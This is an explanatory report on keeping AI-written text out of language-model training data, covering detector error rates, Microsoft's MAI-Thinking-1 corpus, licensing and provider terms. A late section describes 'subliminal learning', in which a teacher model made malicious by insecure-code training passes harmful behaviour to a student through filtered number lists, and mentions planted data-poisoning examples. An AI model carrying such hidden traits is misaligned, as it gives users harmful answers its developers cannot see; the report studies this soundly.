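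AI-text detectors wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, yet on real bilingual pages it flagged 28.5%. The errors clustered within domains, which suggests that the detector was reacting more to site templates than to the prose. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that Binoculars misclassified lists of links, privacy notices, interactive pages and short texts. In Dolezal and colleagues' small test, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts with ten words or fewer and 18% of those with 11 to 50.

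Filtering is also less precise on sites with little AI text. Suppose 5.8% of .gov pages contain AI text, as estimated, and a detector has Open Pangram's error rates for English-only pages. Out of 10,000 pages, it would correctly flag about 418 and wrongly flag about 424, so about half of the pages it removed would be human-written. A lab might do better to use a stricter threshold on such sites or leave them unfiltered.

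Many web pages mix human and AI writing. Visokay and colleagues classify model-revised text as AI text. They tested their detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts co-written by people and language models, with the model typically supplying 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. A lab's choice of detector can therefore determine, even unintentionally, whether co-written text is included in its "human" corpus.

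Machine translation is an especially awkward case because, like rephrasing, it puts human content into machine wording. A lab worried about losing rare words and sentence structures has reason to remove translations, but if it mainly wants human knowledge, removing them discards some of that knowledge, and the loss could be worst in languages with little original text online. Thomas and colleagues left out both translated and synthetic documents when they analysed one of their corpora.

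The origin of even a single text can remain in dispute after close attention. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### Blocking whole sites and testing whole corpora

A lab can judge a website from a sample of its pages and block the whole domain, rather than judging each page separately. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* describes one such method, which discards short pages and pages full of lists, tables or links, runs the Binoculars detector on the remaining prose, and trains a second classifier on the pattern of scores across each site. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) similarly uses detectors to find sites that are mostly machine-written.

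Combining results from several pages of a site can make a mediocre detector much more reliable. If a lab sampled ten pages from each site and blocked the site when Open Pangram flagged at least five, it would catch about 97% of fully AI-written sites and wrongly block fewer than 1 in 20,000 human ones, assuming the rates for English-only pages and independent errors. But the errors aren't independent, because a site's template may trigger the detector and cause it to wrongly flag all ten pages. Blocking domains also works badly for platforms that host thousands of different writers.

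Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, test a whole batch of documents at once. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how sharply the frequency of its rarer phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. (Models tend to disagree less about machine-written text.) The score is the batch's distance from ordinary human text:

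$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

$f$ contains the batch's three measurements, $\mu$ contains their averages in human text from before language models were common, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary together. If the score is above a threshold, the lab discards the worst parts of the corpus until the score falls below it.

The test is far from practical use. In its main trial, the score tracked the amount of contamination well (rank correlation 0.93), but vocabulary variety alone did better (0.97). The team wrote the contamination by hand as repetitive sentences, which are much easier to spot than a chatbot's prose. The first threshold wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical text instead of the intended 5%. A larger calibration sample cut the rate to about 4%, though most of this "human" text also came from templates.

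Computing time is another obstacle. The three models took between about 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core. At that rate, a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need over 100 million core-hours, although graphics processors and a faster first pass would reduce this considerably.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether filtering out suspicious text improved a model. They fine-tuned a small model on a tiny corpus that was 70% synthetic, with eight invented facts mixed in. The model learned nearly all the facts without filtering, so there was no damage for the filter to repair. The filter removed three-quarters of the corpus, including some of the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other. The team attributes the lack of damage to the experiment's design, since the model saw the facts so often that it memorised them.

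### Old web pages and old books

The surest way to avoid AI text is to use only material from before it became common. For web pages, the safest date is when a crawler saved the page, because most pages carry no publication date and an old page may contain newer text. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from crawls between 2019 and 2021, which suggests that those crawls are almost free of AI text. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so there is a lot of this material, although successive crawls save many of the same pages.

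The cost is that the text becomes less and less like what people write now. Thomas and colleagues measured this with their single-year models. If $L(s,t)$ is the test loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$, the penalty for training on the wrong year is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

This penalty grew steadily with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the training text was older than the test text. A lab with a date cut-off always trains on text older than its model's use, since people use the model after the cut-off. Part of the penalty may come from changes in what Common Crawl collects, such as a large expansion in 2017. Test loss also doesn't directly measure knowledge of facts.

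In December 2026, a model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about almost five years of science, software, law and news. It would also miss everything people wrote in that time, even though about three-quarters of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained no AI text. A lab could supply newer facts from trusted sources or give the model a search tool, but it would then have to check those sources for AI text as well.

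Printed books are another source of older text. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July 2026 on ISBNdb, a company that finds printed books in bulk for AI developers to scan. ISBNdb says on its website that books from before language models are "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination", according to an excerpt of the report on Slashdot. The company offers to arrange purchases of 1,000 to 1 million books, according to TechSpot, and promises to keep buyers' names secret. Scanning at this scale usually destroys the books, because workers cut off the spines to feed the pages through a machine.

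Booksellers have received unusual orders, but the buyers and their reasons are mostly unknown. A Dutch antiquarian bookseller told Fortune (2026) that he thought one bulk request was spam, and the email didn't mention AI. *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) describes similar orders to two Irish shops for books on subjects as unrelated as medieval marriage lawsuits and farm tools in eighteenth-century Africa. Fast Company Middle East reports that one shipment was tracked to an Amazon site in Las Vegas that scans books for AI training. It also quotes Anthropic telling the BBC that none of its programmes buys and destroys rare or antiquarian books.

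The seller argues that its books are free of AI text, but that may not be the main reason companies buy them. Books are carefully edited and cover subjects that the web covers poorly. Companies also have a legal reason to buy books. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought was fair use but its downloading of pirated copies was not, as TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade-press article, recounts. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

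Old books can't replace the web. At 100,000 tokens each, a million books would provide 100 billion tokens, about a third of 1% of what Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

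## How Microsoft built a human-only corpus for MAI-Thinking-1

The training corpus for MAI-Thinking-1 includes web pages up to September 2025, PDFs up to December 2025, and books and journals up to March 2026. (Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives a single cut-off of July 2025.) AI text was already common by those dates, so how much of it remains in the corpus depends on how well Microsoft's filters removed it.

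### What Microsoft claims

Microsoft AI says in its June 2026 technical report that it put no text generated by language models into pre-training, made "an effort to avoid and remove AI-generated content" from the sources it collected, and did not distil from other companies' models. A lab can avoid adding generated text entirely, because it knows whether it has generated any. Removing AI text that it collected by accident is much harder, and Microsoft claims only to have made an effort. The distillation claim covers only other companies' models, and Microsoft did train on its own models' output on a large scale after pre-training.

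Microsoft has dropped a fourth claim, its launch-day description of the data as "commercially licensed". Microsoft AI's launch post, updated in August 2026, now calls the data "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". The original phrase was hard to defend, since more than half of the training tokens were code, mostly from public GitHub repositories, and much of the rest came from crawled web pages. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a newsletter article about the model, says that Microsoft pre-trained "primarily on licensed material", which is also hard to reconcile with that mixture.

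Microsoft may be able to trace its data, but its customers can't, because it withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. Kili Technology, which sells training data services, points out that Microsoft names every tool it used but no data provider.

### From 1.2 trillion pages to a few billion

Most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawler, which follows site owners' instructions about what it may collect. The table shows what happened to these pages at each of the main steps that Microsoft AI describes.

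| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | About 1.2 trillion |
| After removing policy violations, adult content, blocklisted sites and overlap with the PDF collection | 794 billion |
| After removing exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 190 billion, of which 73.4 billion in English |
| English pages in the general collection after quality filtering | About 4.6 billion |

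To filter pages by quality, Microsoft trained models to score each one on traits such as educational value, factual reliability and reasoning. It discarded the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages, then applied simpler rules about word counts, punctuation and repeated phrases. About one in sixteen of the deduplicated English pages reached the general collection. Microsoft processed Common Crawl the same way, which added another 2.8 billion English pages. Separate pipelines extracted scientific and technical pages, pages about code, and a few valuable sites such as Wikipedia.

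To find AI text, Microsoft scored pages with its own detector, and people inspected websites to identify those with large amounts of it. Microsoft then removed those sites entirely. Blocking whole sites makes sense for content farms, but a newspaper that used a chatbot for a tenth of its articles would probably stay in the corpus, along with those articles. (A diagram in the report also puts AI-content filtering in the final processing step, so there may have been a second pass.)

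Microsoft doesn't report the detector's error rates or threshold, the number of blocked sites, or an estimate of how much AI text remained. The page counts don't fill these gaps, because the total is 794 billion both after policy filtering and before deduplication. The error rates in the previous section imply that even a good detector can leave a crawl with several per cent AI text.

The other filters would also have changed the share of AI text, but it is hard to say in which direction. Deduplication removes families of pages built from the same template, which probably include a lot of machine-written spam. The quality filter favours clear, informative prose, which is the kind chatbots write. Microsoft also built a collection of long-form writing from sites that magazines and reading aggregators link to. This collection probably contains much less AI text than an ordinary crawl.

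### Models that delete text but do not write it

Standard extraction software often drops equations and code from technical pages. For science pages, Microsoft therefore split each page into sections, kept every equation and block of code whole, and restricted a language model to labeling each section "keep" or "remove". Microsoft says the model could only keep or delete the original text, so it added no wording.

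If the worry is that models will learn from other models' prose, filtering text with a model is much safer than rephrasing it with one. The filter can't add anything that wasn't already on the web. But if it tends to reject unusual styles or subjects, these become rarer in the corpus or disappear, even though people wrote every word that remains. In the story-writing experiment of Guo, Shang and colleagues, a grammar filter sped up the loss of variety in this way. Microsoft's filter runs once on human text instead of once per generation, so its losses don't compound, but it discards 70% of English pages and could still narrow the corpus considerably.

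Microsoft used models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to help select its training text. A small one converted every web page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's meaning. Microsoft fed these embeddings to its quality and topic classifiers and also used them to find documents with similar content. A larger Qwen3 model graded pages about code, using a prompt that Microsoft had tuned with about 2,000 human labels. A competitor's models therefore influenced which human text Microsoft kept, but this isn't distillation in the usual sense, because MAI-Thinking-1 never trained on text that Qwen generated.

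### Most of the corpus is code

After processing, Microsoft had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens. For the 30-trillion-token pre-training run, it used some sources several times and others only in part.

| Source | Training tokens | Share of the run | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 16.4 trillion | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science, technology and engineering | 4.7 trillion | 15.8% | 2.17 |
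| Web text | 4.5 trillion | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Maths | 1.6 trillion | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 1.4 trillion | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 0.9 trillion | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 0.5 trillion | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Code is the weakest point in the claim to a human-only corpus. The GitHub data run to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants, and include commits, pull requests, reviews and comments as well as finished files. Microsoft removed generated files that it could recognise from their names or folders, but conventional programming tools produce those files, and Microsoft describes no filter for code written by a language model. In discussing contaminated test questions, it also says that copies of benchmarks on GitHub typically come with model-generated answers.

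If AI assistants wrote 5% of the code tokens (a figure chosen only for illustration), the run would have included about 820 billion tokens of AI-written code, or 2.7% of the total. That might do little harm, because programmers run and correct code before they publish it, and reviewers approve many of the changes. AI-written code on GitHub is therefore closer to checked output than to unfiltered model output. It is still synthetic data, though, and there could easily be more of it than of the AI-written text the web filter missed.

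Microsoft describes its filters for PDFs and books as targeting spam, scanning errors and poor quality, and doesn't mention an AI detector. It also excluded Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, mainly to keep test questions out of training. This may also have helped keep out synthetic text, because the site hosts many model-written datasets.

The table also shows that high-quality human-written maths was scarce. Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of it and went through them more than five times, while leaving at least 12.5 trillion tokens of web pages, PDFs and multilingual text unused. Synthetic data would probably have been most useful for maths. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from rewriting web pages as maths problems.

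### A ranking that reversed at scale

Microsoft chose the mixture of training data by training several thousand small models on different combinations of sources. It scored them mainly by their test loss on private material, with half the weight on code. Some of this material came from conversations between people and earlier Microsoft models, so AI-written text slightly influenced the mixture even though it was not in the training data.

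In work on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft had found that results from small models don't always predict which data mixture will work best for large ones. Small models predicted science text better after training on a mixture heavy in science than on one heavy in code. Microsoft then trained two much larger models, one on each mixture, with 23 billion active parameters each (those a model uses for any one token) and about 20 trillion tokens of training data. The model trained on the science-heavy mixture did better at first, but the one trained on the code-heavy mixture overtook it partway through, even on science text.

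Microsoft hypothesizes that two of the science sources were high in quality but repetitive and not very varied, though it reports no test of this. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Nothing suggests that either was synthetic, but synthetic text is often also high in quality and low in variety, so its benefits could also shrink or reverse in longer runs. The largest comparisons of mixed and human-only training used 1 trillion tokens, which may be too few to reveal such a reversal.

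### Synthetic data after pre-training

As in pre-training, Microsoft added no synthetic sources during mid-training, although many labs introduce them at this stage. It used another 3.55 trillion tokens from its existing corpus, with 55% code, 35% science and maths, and 10% other text.

Reinforcement learning was different. Bouchard, in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, calls Microsoft's claim narrower than "no synthetic data", and Kili Technology says that the rule "breaks in RL". Microsoft AI is open about this. Its later training used several kinds of generated material:

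- **Programming tasks.** Microsoft turned 102 million GitHub pull requests into 265,617 verified tasks, in which the model had to fix real software and pass its tests. An AI agent rewrote unclear task descriptions. Where the software ran but the original task was unusable, Microsoft generated new tasks and tests.
- **Tool use.** From short descriptions in plain English, language models built more than 150 simulated settings, such as travel booking, and 130,000 tasks to carry out in them.
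- **Maths and science questions.** Microsoft extracted more than 5 million questions with checkable answers from textbooks, forums and other sources. A model rewrote multiple-choice and proof questions as open-ended ones.
- **Instructions and factual questions.** Microsoft combined material that people had written with synthetic examples.

Microsoft mostly attributes this writing to "an LLM" without naming it, so outsiders can't tell whether another company's model was involved. A model that writes tasks has less influence on MAI-Thinking-1 than one that writes answers, because MAI-Thinking-1 learned from its own attempts at the tasks. But the tasks still reflect some model's prediction of what users ask for.

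MAI-Thinking-1 was also trained on the output of earlier models. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science, one for agentic coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by fine-tuning a single model on their output. Whenever a new base model was ready, Microsoft could fine-tune it on reasoning from the previous model to carry over what that model had learned. This process is much like the loop in the collapse experiments, except that tests and other graders judged the output and each new base model had trained on the human corpus.

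Microsoft's findings about this step fit the research on collapse fairly well. About a million reasoning traces were enough, and using many more risked narrowing the range of the model's output. Traces from several late stages of training worked better than traces from the final model alone, possibly because they were more varied. More surprisingly, including some traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only successful ones.

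Microsoft's report treats model collapse as a risk of self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own reasoning, but does not give it as a reason for excluding synthetic text from pre-training. During self-distillation, Microsoft used dropout, randomly switching off 15% of certain internal signals, and says that this "helps prevent model collapse".

### Starting without borrowed reasoning

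A lab can get a reasoning model started by fine-tuning it on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Microsoft instead began reinforcement learning with a model that, it says, had never been trained on such reasoning. The training data included web pages from as late as September 2025, so this claim depends on how well Microsoft filtered out AI-generated text. At first, Microsoft simply prompted the model to think before answering and limited each answer to 8,000 tokens. It then raised the limit in stages to 128,000.

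Early runs sometimes collapsed in a different sense, with test scores suddenly dropping. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities, and these differences built up over time. Returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the damage was already in the model's weights. Microsoft recovered by fine-tuning a fresh mid-trained model on reasoning from the failed run and continuing from there. These failures became less frequent as Microsoft fixed the software.

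Traces from another model would probably have shortened the run and left less time for errors to accumulate, though they would not have fixed the mismatch. Microsoft accepts that distillation is a faster way to acquire abilities, but does not estimate how much time or money it would have saved. Its largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 chips, including 4,096 used only to generate the model's attempts.

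### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft AI argues that a model trained to imitate another remains tied to that model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It considers a model that learns tasks for itself easier to steer. It also argues that developers can't fully understand or reliably improve a model if they can't account for what shaped it.

These arguments are stronger against distilling from a competitor than against synthetic data in general. If Microsoft had its own model rewrite human web pages and recorded the source page of each version, the text would be traceable and involve no outside teacher model. Microsoft also doesn't object to synthetic text on principle, since its researchers trained the Phi family of small models largely on it.

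Microsoft reports no experiment on whether avoiding distillation makes a model easier to steer. On instruction following, MAI-Thinking-1 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 69 to 50 on one test but trailed it slightly on two others, by 85 to 86 and 53 to 57. Those differences could have many causes besides distillation.

### How well the model did

The fairest evidence about the corpus comes from the base model, MAI-Base-1, before reinforcement learning. It has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Microsoft AI measured how well MAI-Base-1 and four open-weight models from other companies predicted private texts. It used bits per byte, a form of test loss (lower is better) that allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens.

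| Base model | Code | Questions and answers | Science | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.240 | 0.434 | 0.394 | 0.379 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.259 | 0.463 | 0.439 | 0.428 |

MAI-Base-1 came second on every test, behind a model with 1.4 times as many active parameters. But Microsoft chose the tests, took the code in them from its own training software, and had tuned its data mixture to do well on this kind of material. Tests that measure how well a model predicts specially commissioned text may also favour a model trained on human writing, as the tests in Zhu and colleagues' comparison probably did.

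The finished model did less well against its rivals. The table gives scores in per cent, and a dash means Microsoft found no published score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| HMMT 2026 (competition maths) | 84.9 | – | – | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
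| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.7 | – | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

The launch post describes the model as level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair, but all five rivals with a published score were ahead of it. The model came last of eight on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft had not trained it specifically on command-line tasks, so that result may have little to do with the pre-training corpus.

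Human raters compared the models' answers to 1,276 everyday requests without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 over Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against Opus 4.6, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 43% of cases and Opus in 52%. MAI-Thinking-1's advantage over Sonnet came from conciseness and style, and the two were about equal on factual accuracy.

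These results show that a lab can build a competitive model without adding synthetic text to pre-training. They don't show that leaving it out made the model better, because Microsoft published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on some synthetic text. Microsoft could have made one with its standard test for a new dataset, which was to make the dataset half of the mixture, train a model from scratch and measure the effect on test loss. It may have run this test on synthetic data without reporting the result.

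### Later Microsoft models

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a larger base model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that it outperformed the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Business Insider. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't check it. The comparison was also between two complete models, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the data rather than the design.

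In November, the company released seven smaller or more specialised models for uses such as coding, cybersecurity and images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes them mainly on price and performance. MAI-Thinking-1 remained the reasoning model in the company's range.

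## Other reasons for excluding synthetic data, and what exclusion costs

Some reasons for excluding synthetic data would remain even if model collapse never happened. Microsoft said it chose a human-only pre-training corpus to keep its data traceable and to stay independent of other companies' models. Other developers have legal reasons for leaving out synthetic text, and some researchers worry about what a model picks up from a teacher model in a single round of training.

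### Licences

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, code and old books. They accepted only text that was in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They also decided to "avoid synthetic content that was generated by an LLM" (large language model). People have released model-written datasets under open licences, but the models behind them had trained on unlicensed text, and it is not legally settled whether anyone can license such output freely.

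This objection is about ownership, so it applies however good the synthetic text is. It covers only datasets that the team knew were model-written. The team's filters target other languages, poor quality, scanning errors, toxic content and personal information, but none detects AI-written text. Six of the 52 web crawls it used date from after ChatGPT's release, and they supplied 14% of the words extracted from all 52. The corpus also contains transcripts of people speaking in 1.1 million YouTube videos. The team made these with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, so the text is model-written and includes any mistakes Whisper made.

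To test the corpus, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The table compares them with similarly sized models trained on unlicensed text. The average covers 11 tests. MMLU tests knowledge, HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
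| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma performed about as well as models from 2023 and early 2024 that had the same training budget. It was strong on knowledge and code but weak on common sense, probably because few personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages are openly licensed. Qwen3 did far better, but it had 18 to 36 times as much training.

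Kandpal and colleagues also trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora. The model trained on Comma's data scored 40.8 on average, and the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, scored 43.7. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, a blog post from one of the groups behind the project, attributes the gap to FineWeb's much larger pool of pages, which allowed stricter filtering. Neither corpus has synthetic text added on purpose, so the gap measures the performance lost by using only openly licensed text, not by excluding model output.

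Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) give the best reply on licensing in *MixtureVitae*. They built a 211-billion-token corpus from permissively licensed and other low-risk text, then added a large amount of synthetic instructions and worked reasoning, which they say came only from permissively licensed models working from permissively licensed or public-domain material. When they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, the model trained on this mixture solved 53% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 6% for the model trained on Comma's data.

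Part of that lead comes from human-written text in the instruction data, which includes GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions. In a smaller experiment, removing all the instruction and maths data cut the score from 47% to 3%, but that removed the human and synthetic parts together.

MixtureVitae does not remove the legal doubt either. Nguyen and colleagues check the licence on the generating model, whereas Kandpal and colleagues worry about the text that model was trained on. A company can put an open licence on a model it trained on unlicensed books. A generator trained only on openly licensed text would avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes new documents from its own training corpus, and this might work well with an openly licensed corpus. However, Comma itself would probably be too weak to write good maths.

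### Contracts with model providers

A lab that buys access to another company's model also accepts that company's terms, which may restrict training on the model's output. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, consumers own what the chatbot writes for them but may not use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The *Business Terms* have a similar ban with two exceptions. Customers may use output to build models that sort or classify data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The *Services Agreement* repeats the ban "except for a Permitted Exception".

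Anthropic's terms for schools forbid customers from accessing its services to train competing AI models without its express approval. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same clause from Anthropic's commercial terms, which also forbid customers from helping anyone else do this.

These terms are a good reason not to distil from a competitor without permission, but a weak reason to exclude all synthetic data, because a lab can generate text with its own model or with an open-weight model whose licence allows it. They also have little bearing on AI text that a lab collects by accident. A contract normally binds the people who agreed to it, and a lab that crawls a page containing a chatbot's answer may never have agreed to the chatbot's terms.

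Third-party datasets are harder to judge because their origins get obscured as people reuse them. MixtureVitae has a stated rule about permissively licensed generators, yet it includes MetaMathQA, a maths dataset generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A developer who downloads such a dataset may see only the open licence attached to it. A lab that excludes all synthetic datasets doesn't have to investigate each one, which may matter a lot to a company that expects lawsuits.

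### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Synthetic text can also pass on the habits of the teacher model that wrote it. This is usually unsurprising, since a student model that imitates a teacher's opinions will tend to share them, and a lab can look for such content and remove it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which a student picked up a teacher's trait from text that contained no detectable sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

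Researchers told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training, and more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes a student whose teacher loved cats: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

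Teacher models passed on harmful traits in the same way. When the teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code, the student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers. This happened even though the team had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. The mathematics of one small training step suggests why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change $\Delta$, so that its weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the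 squared difference, its weights change by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar theorem. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, so the argument fails.

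Subliminal learning gives little reason to exclude synthetic text from pre-training, because a new model normally starts from random weights and so shares no base with the model that wrote the text. The danger is greater in post-training, where labs often fine-tune a model on the output of closely related models. Microsoft did this when it combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1, and its human-only pre-training corpus would not have protected against subliminal learning at that stage.

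Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. They have found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If this explanation is right, the effect is less of a risk for labs that train all of a model's weights.

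### Errors, style and mistaken identity

A student model can learn mistakes stated in generated text even if it doesn't share a base model with the generator. A generator that misunderstands a topic will repeat the mistake across many documents, and the student will learn it as though many sources agreed. Human text is full of errors too, but different people tend to make different ones. Errors in synthetic data don't necessarily cancel its benefit. Training on Yang and colleagues' generated documents helped even though they contained more mistakes than real documents.

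*The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026), a talk about the models of the coding company Poolside, offers the rule of thumb that a model given too hard a generation task falls back on its biases, making its output less correct and less varied. Poolside therefore divides such tasks into steps. To generate a novel, for example, its models first decide on the setting, characters and plot, then write the chapters one at a time.

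A model trained on another model's outputs sometimes calls itself by that model's name. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often called itself ChatGPT. This may have resulted from distillation, but a crawl of the public web could have the same effect, because the web contains many chatbot replies that mention ChatGPT. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on a later model, R1, DeepSeek said that V3's base model had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

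A lab can correct a wrong name in post-training with a modest number of examples. A uniform prose style would probably be harder to correct, because style affects every sentence and the fine-tuning data is often model-written as well. The DeepSeek case also shows that a policy against deliberately adding synthetic data doesn't keep out all model-written text. A lab that wants to avoid the habits of another company's model has to filter the web pages it trains on, as Microsoft tried to do.

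### What other developers say they do

Few developers have published a rule against synthetic text. The table covers four projects that exclude it or use little of it in pre-training.

| Project | Pre-training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | None added, and an effort to remove AI text from the web | Generated tasks, and reasoning written by Microsoft's own models |
| Comma | No synthetic text from language models, for licensing reasons | None, since the team released only base models |
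| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | None added on purpose, but AI answers among the web pages | Model-written reasoning and answers |
| Apertus | Almost all web text and code, with a little synthetic task data at the end | Large amounts of synthetic data, after filtering |

DeepSeek's statement describes one base model from 2024. It is not a promise about later ones.

Apertus is a pair of open models from Swiss universities, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, took unusual care over permission. If a website's owner had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, they removed its pages from every earlier crawl as well, back to 2013. They had no comparable objection to synthetic text. The last of five pre-training stages included a set of synthetic instructions in many languages. Together with other task data, it made up only about 0.1% of that stage's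 mixture. (They also planted a few synthetic examples earlier, for research on data poisoning.)

In post-training, by contrast, the team fine-tuned Apertus on about 3.8 million examples, many of them synthetic. In a further stage, it trained the model on replies from five Llama and Qwen models, among others. The team treated human or synthetic origin as one early clue to a dataset's quality and inspected datasets by hand for invented facts, rambling answers and repetitive phrasing. For maths and code, it preferred datasets with verified solutions. The fine-tuning data also included 299,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a project that emphasises legal compliance still trained on OpenAI's output.

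Most large companies disclose too little for a comparison like this. EleutherAI says that lawsuits over training data have made companies much more secretive since 2023, and some researchers have told the group that lawsuits prevented them from publishing their work on data. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's silence about synthetic text whether it uses any.

### Developers that chose synthetic text

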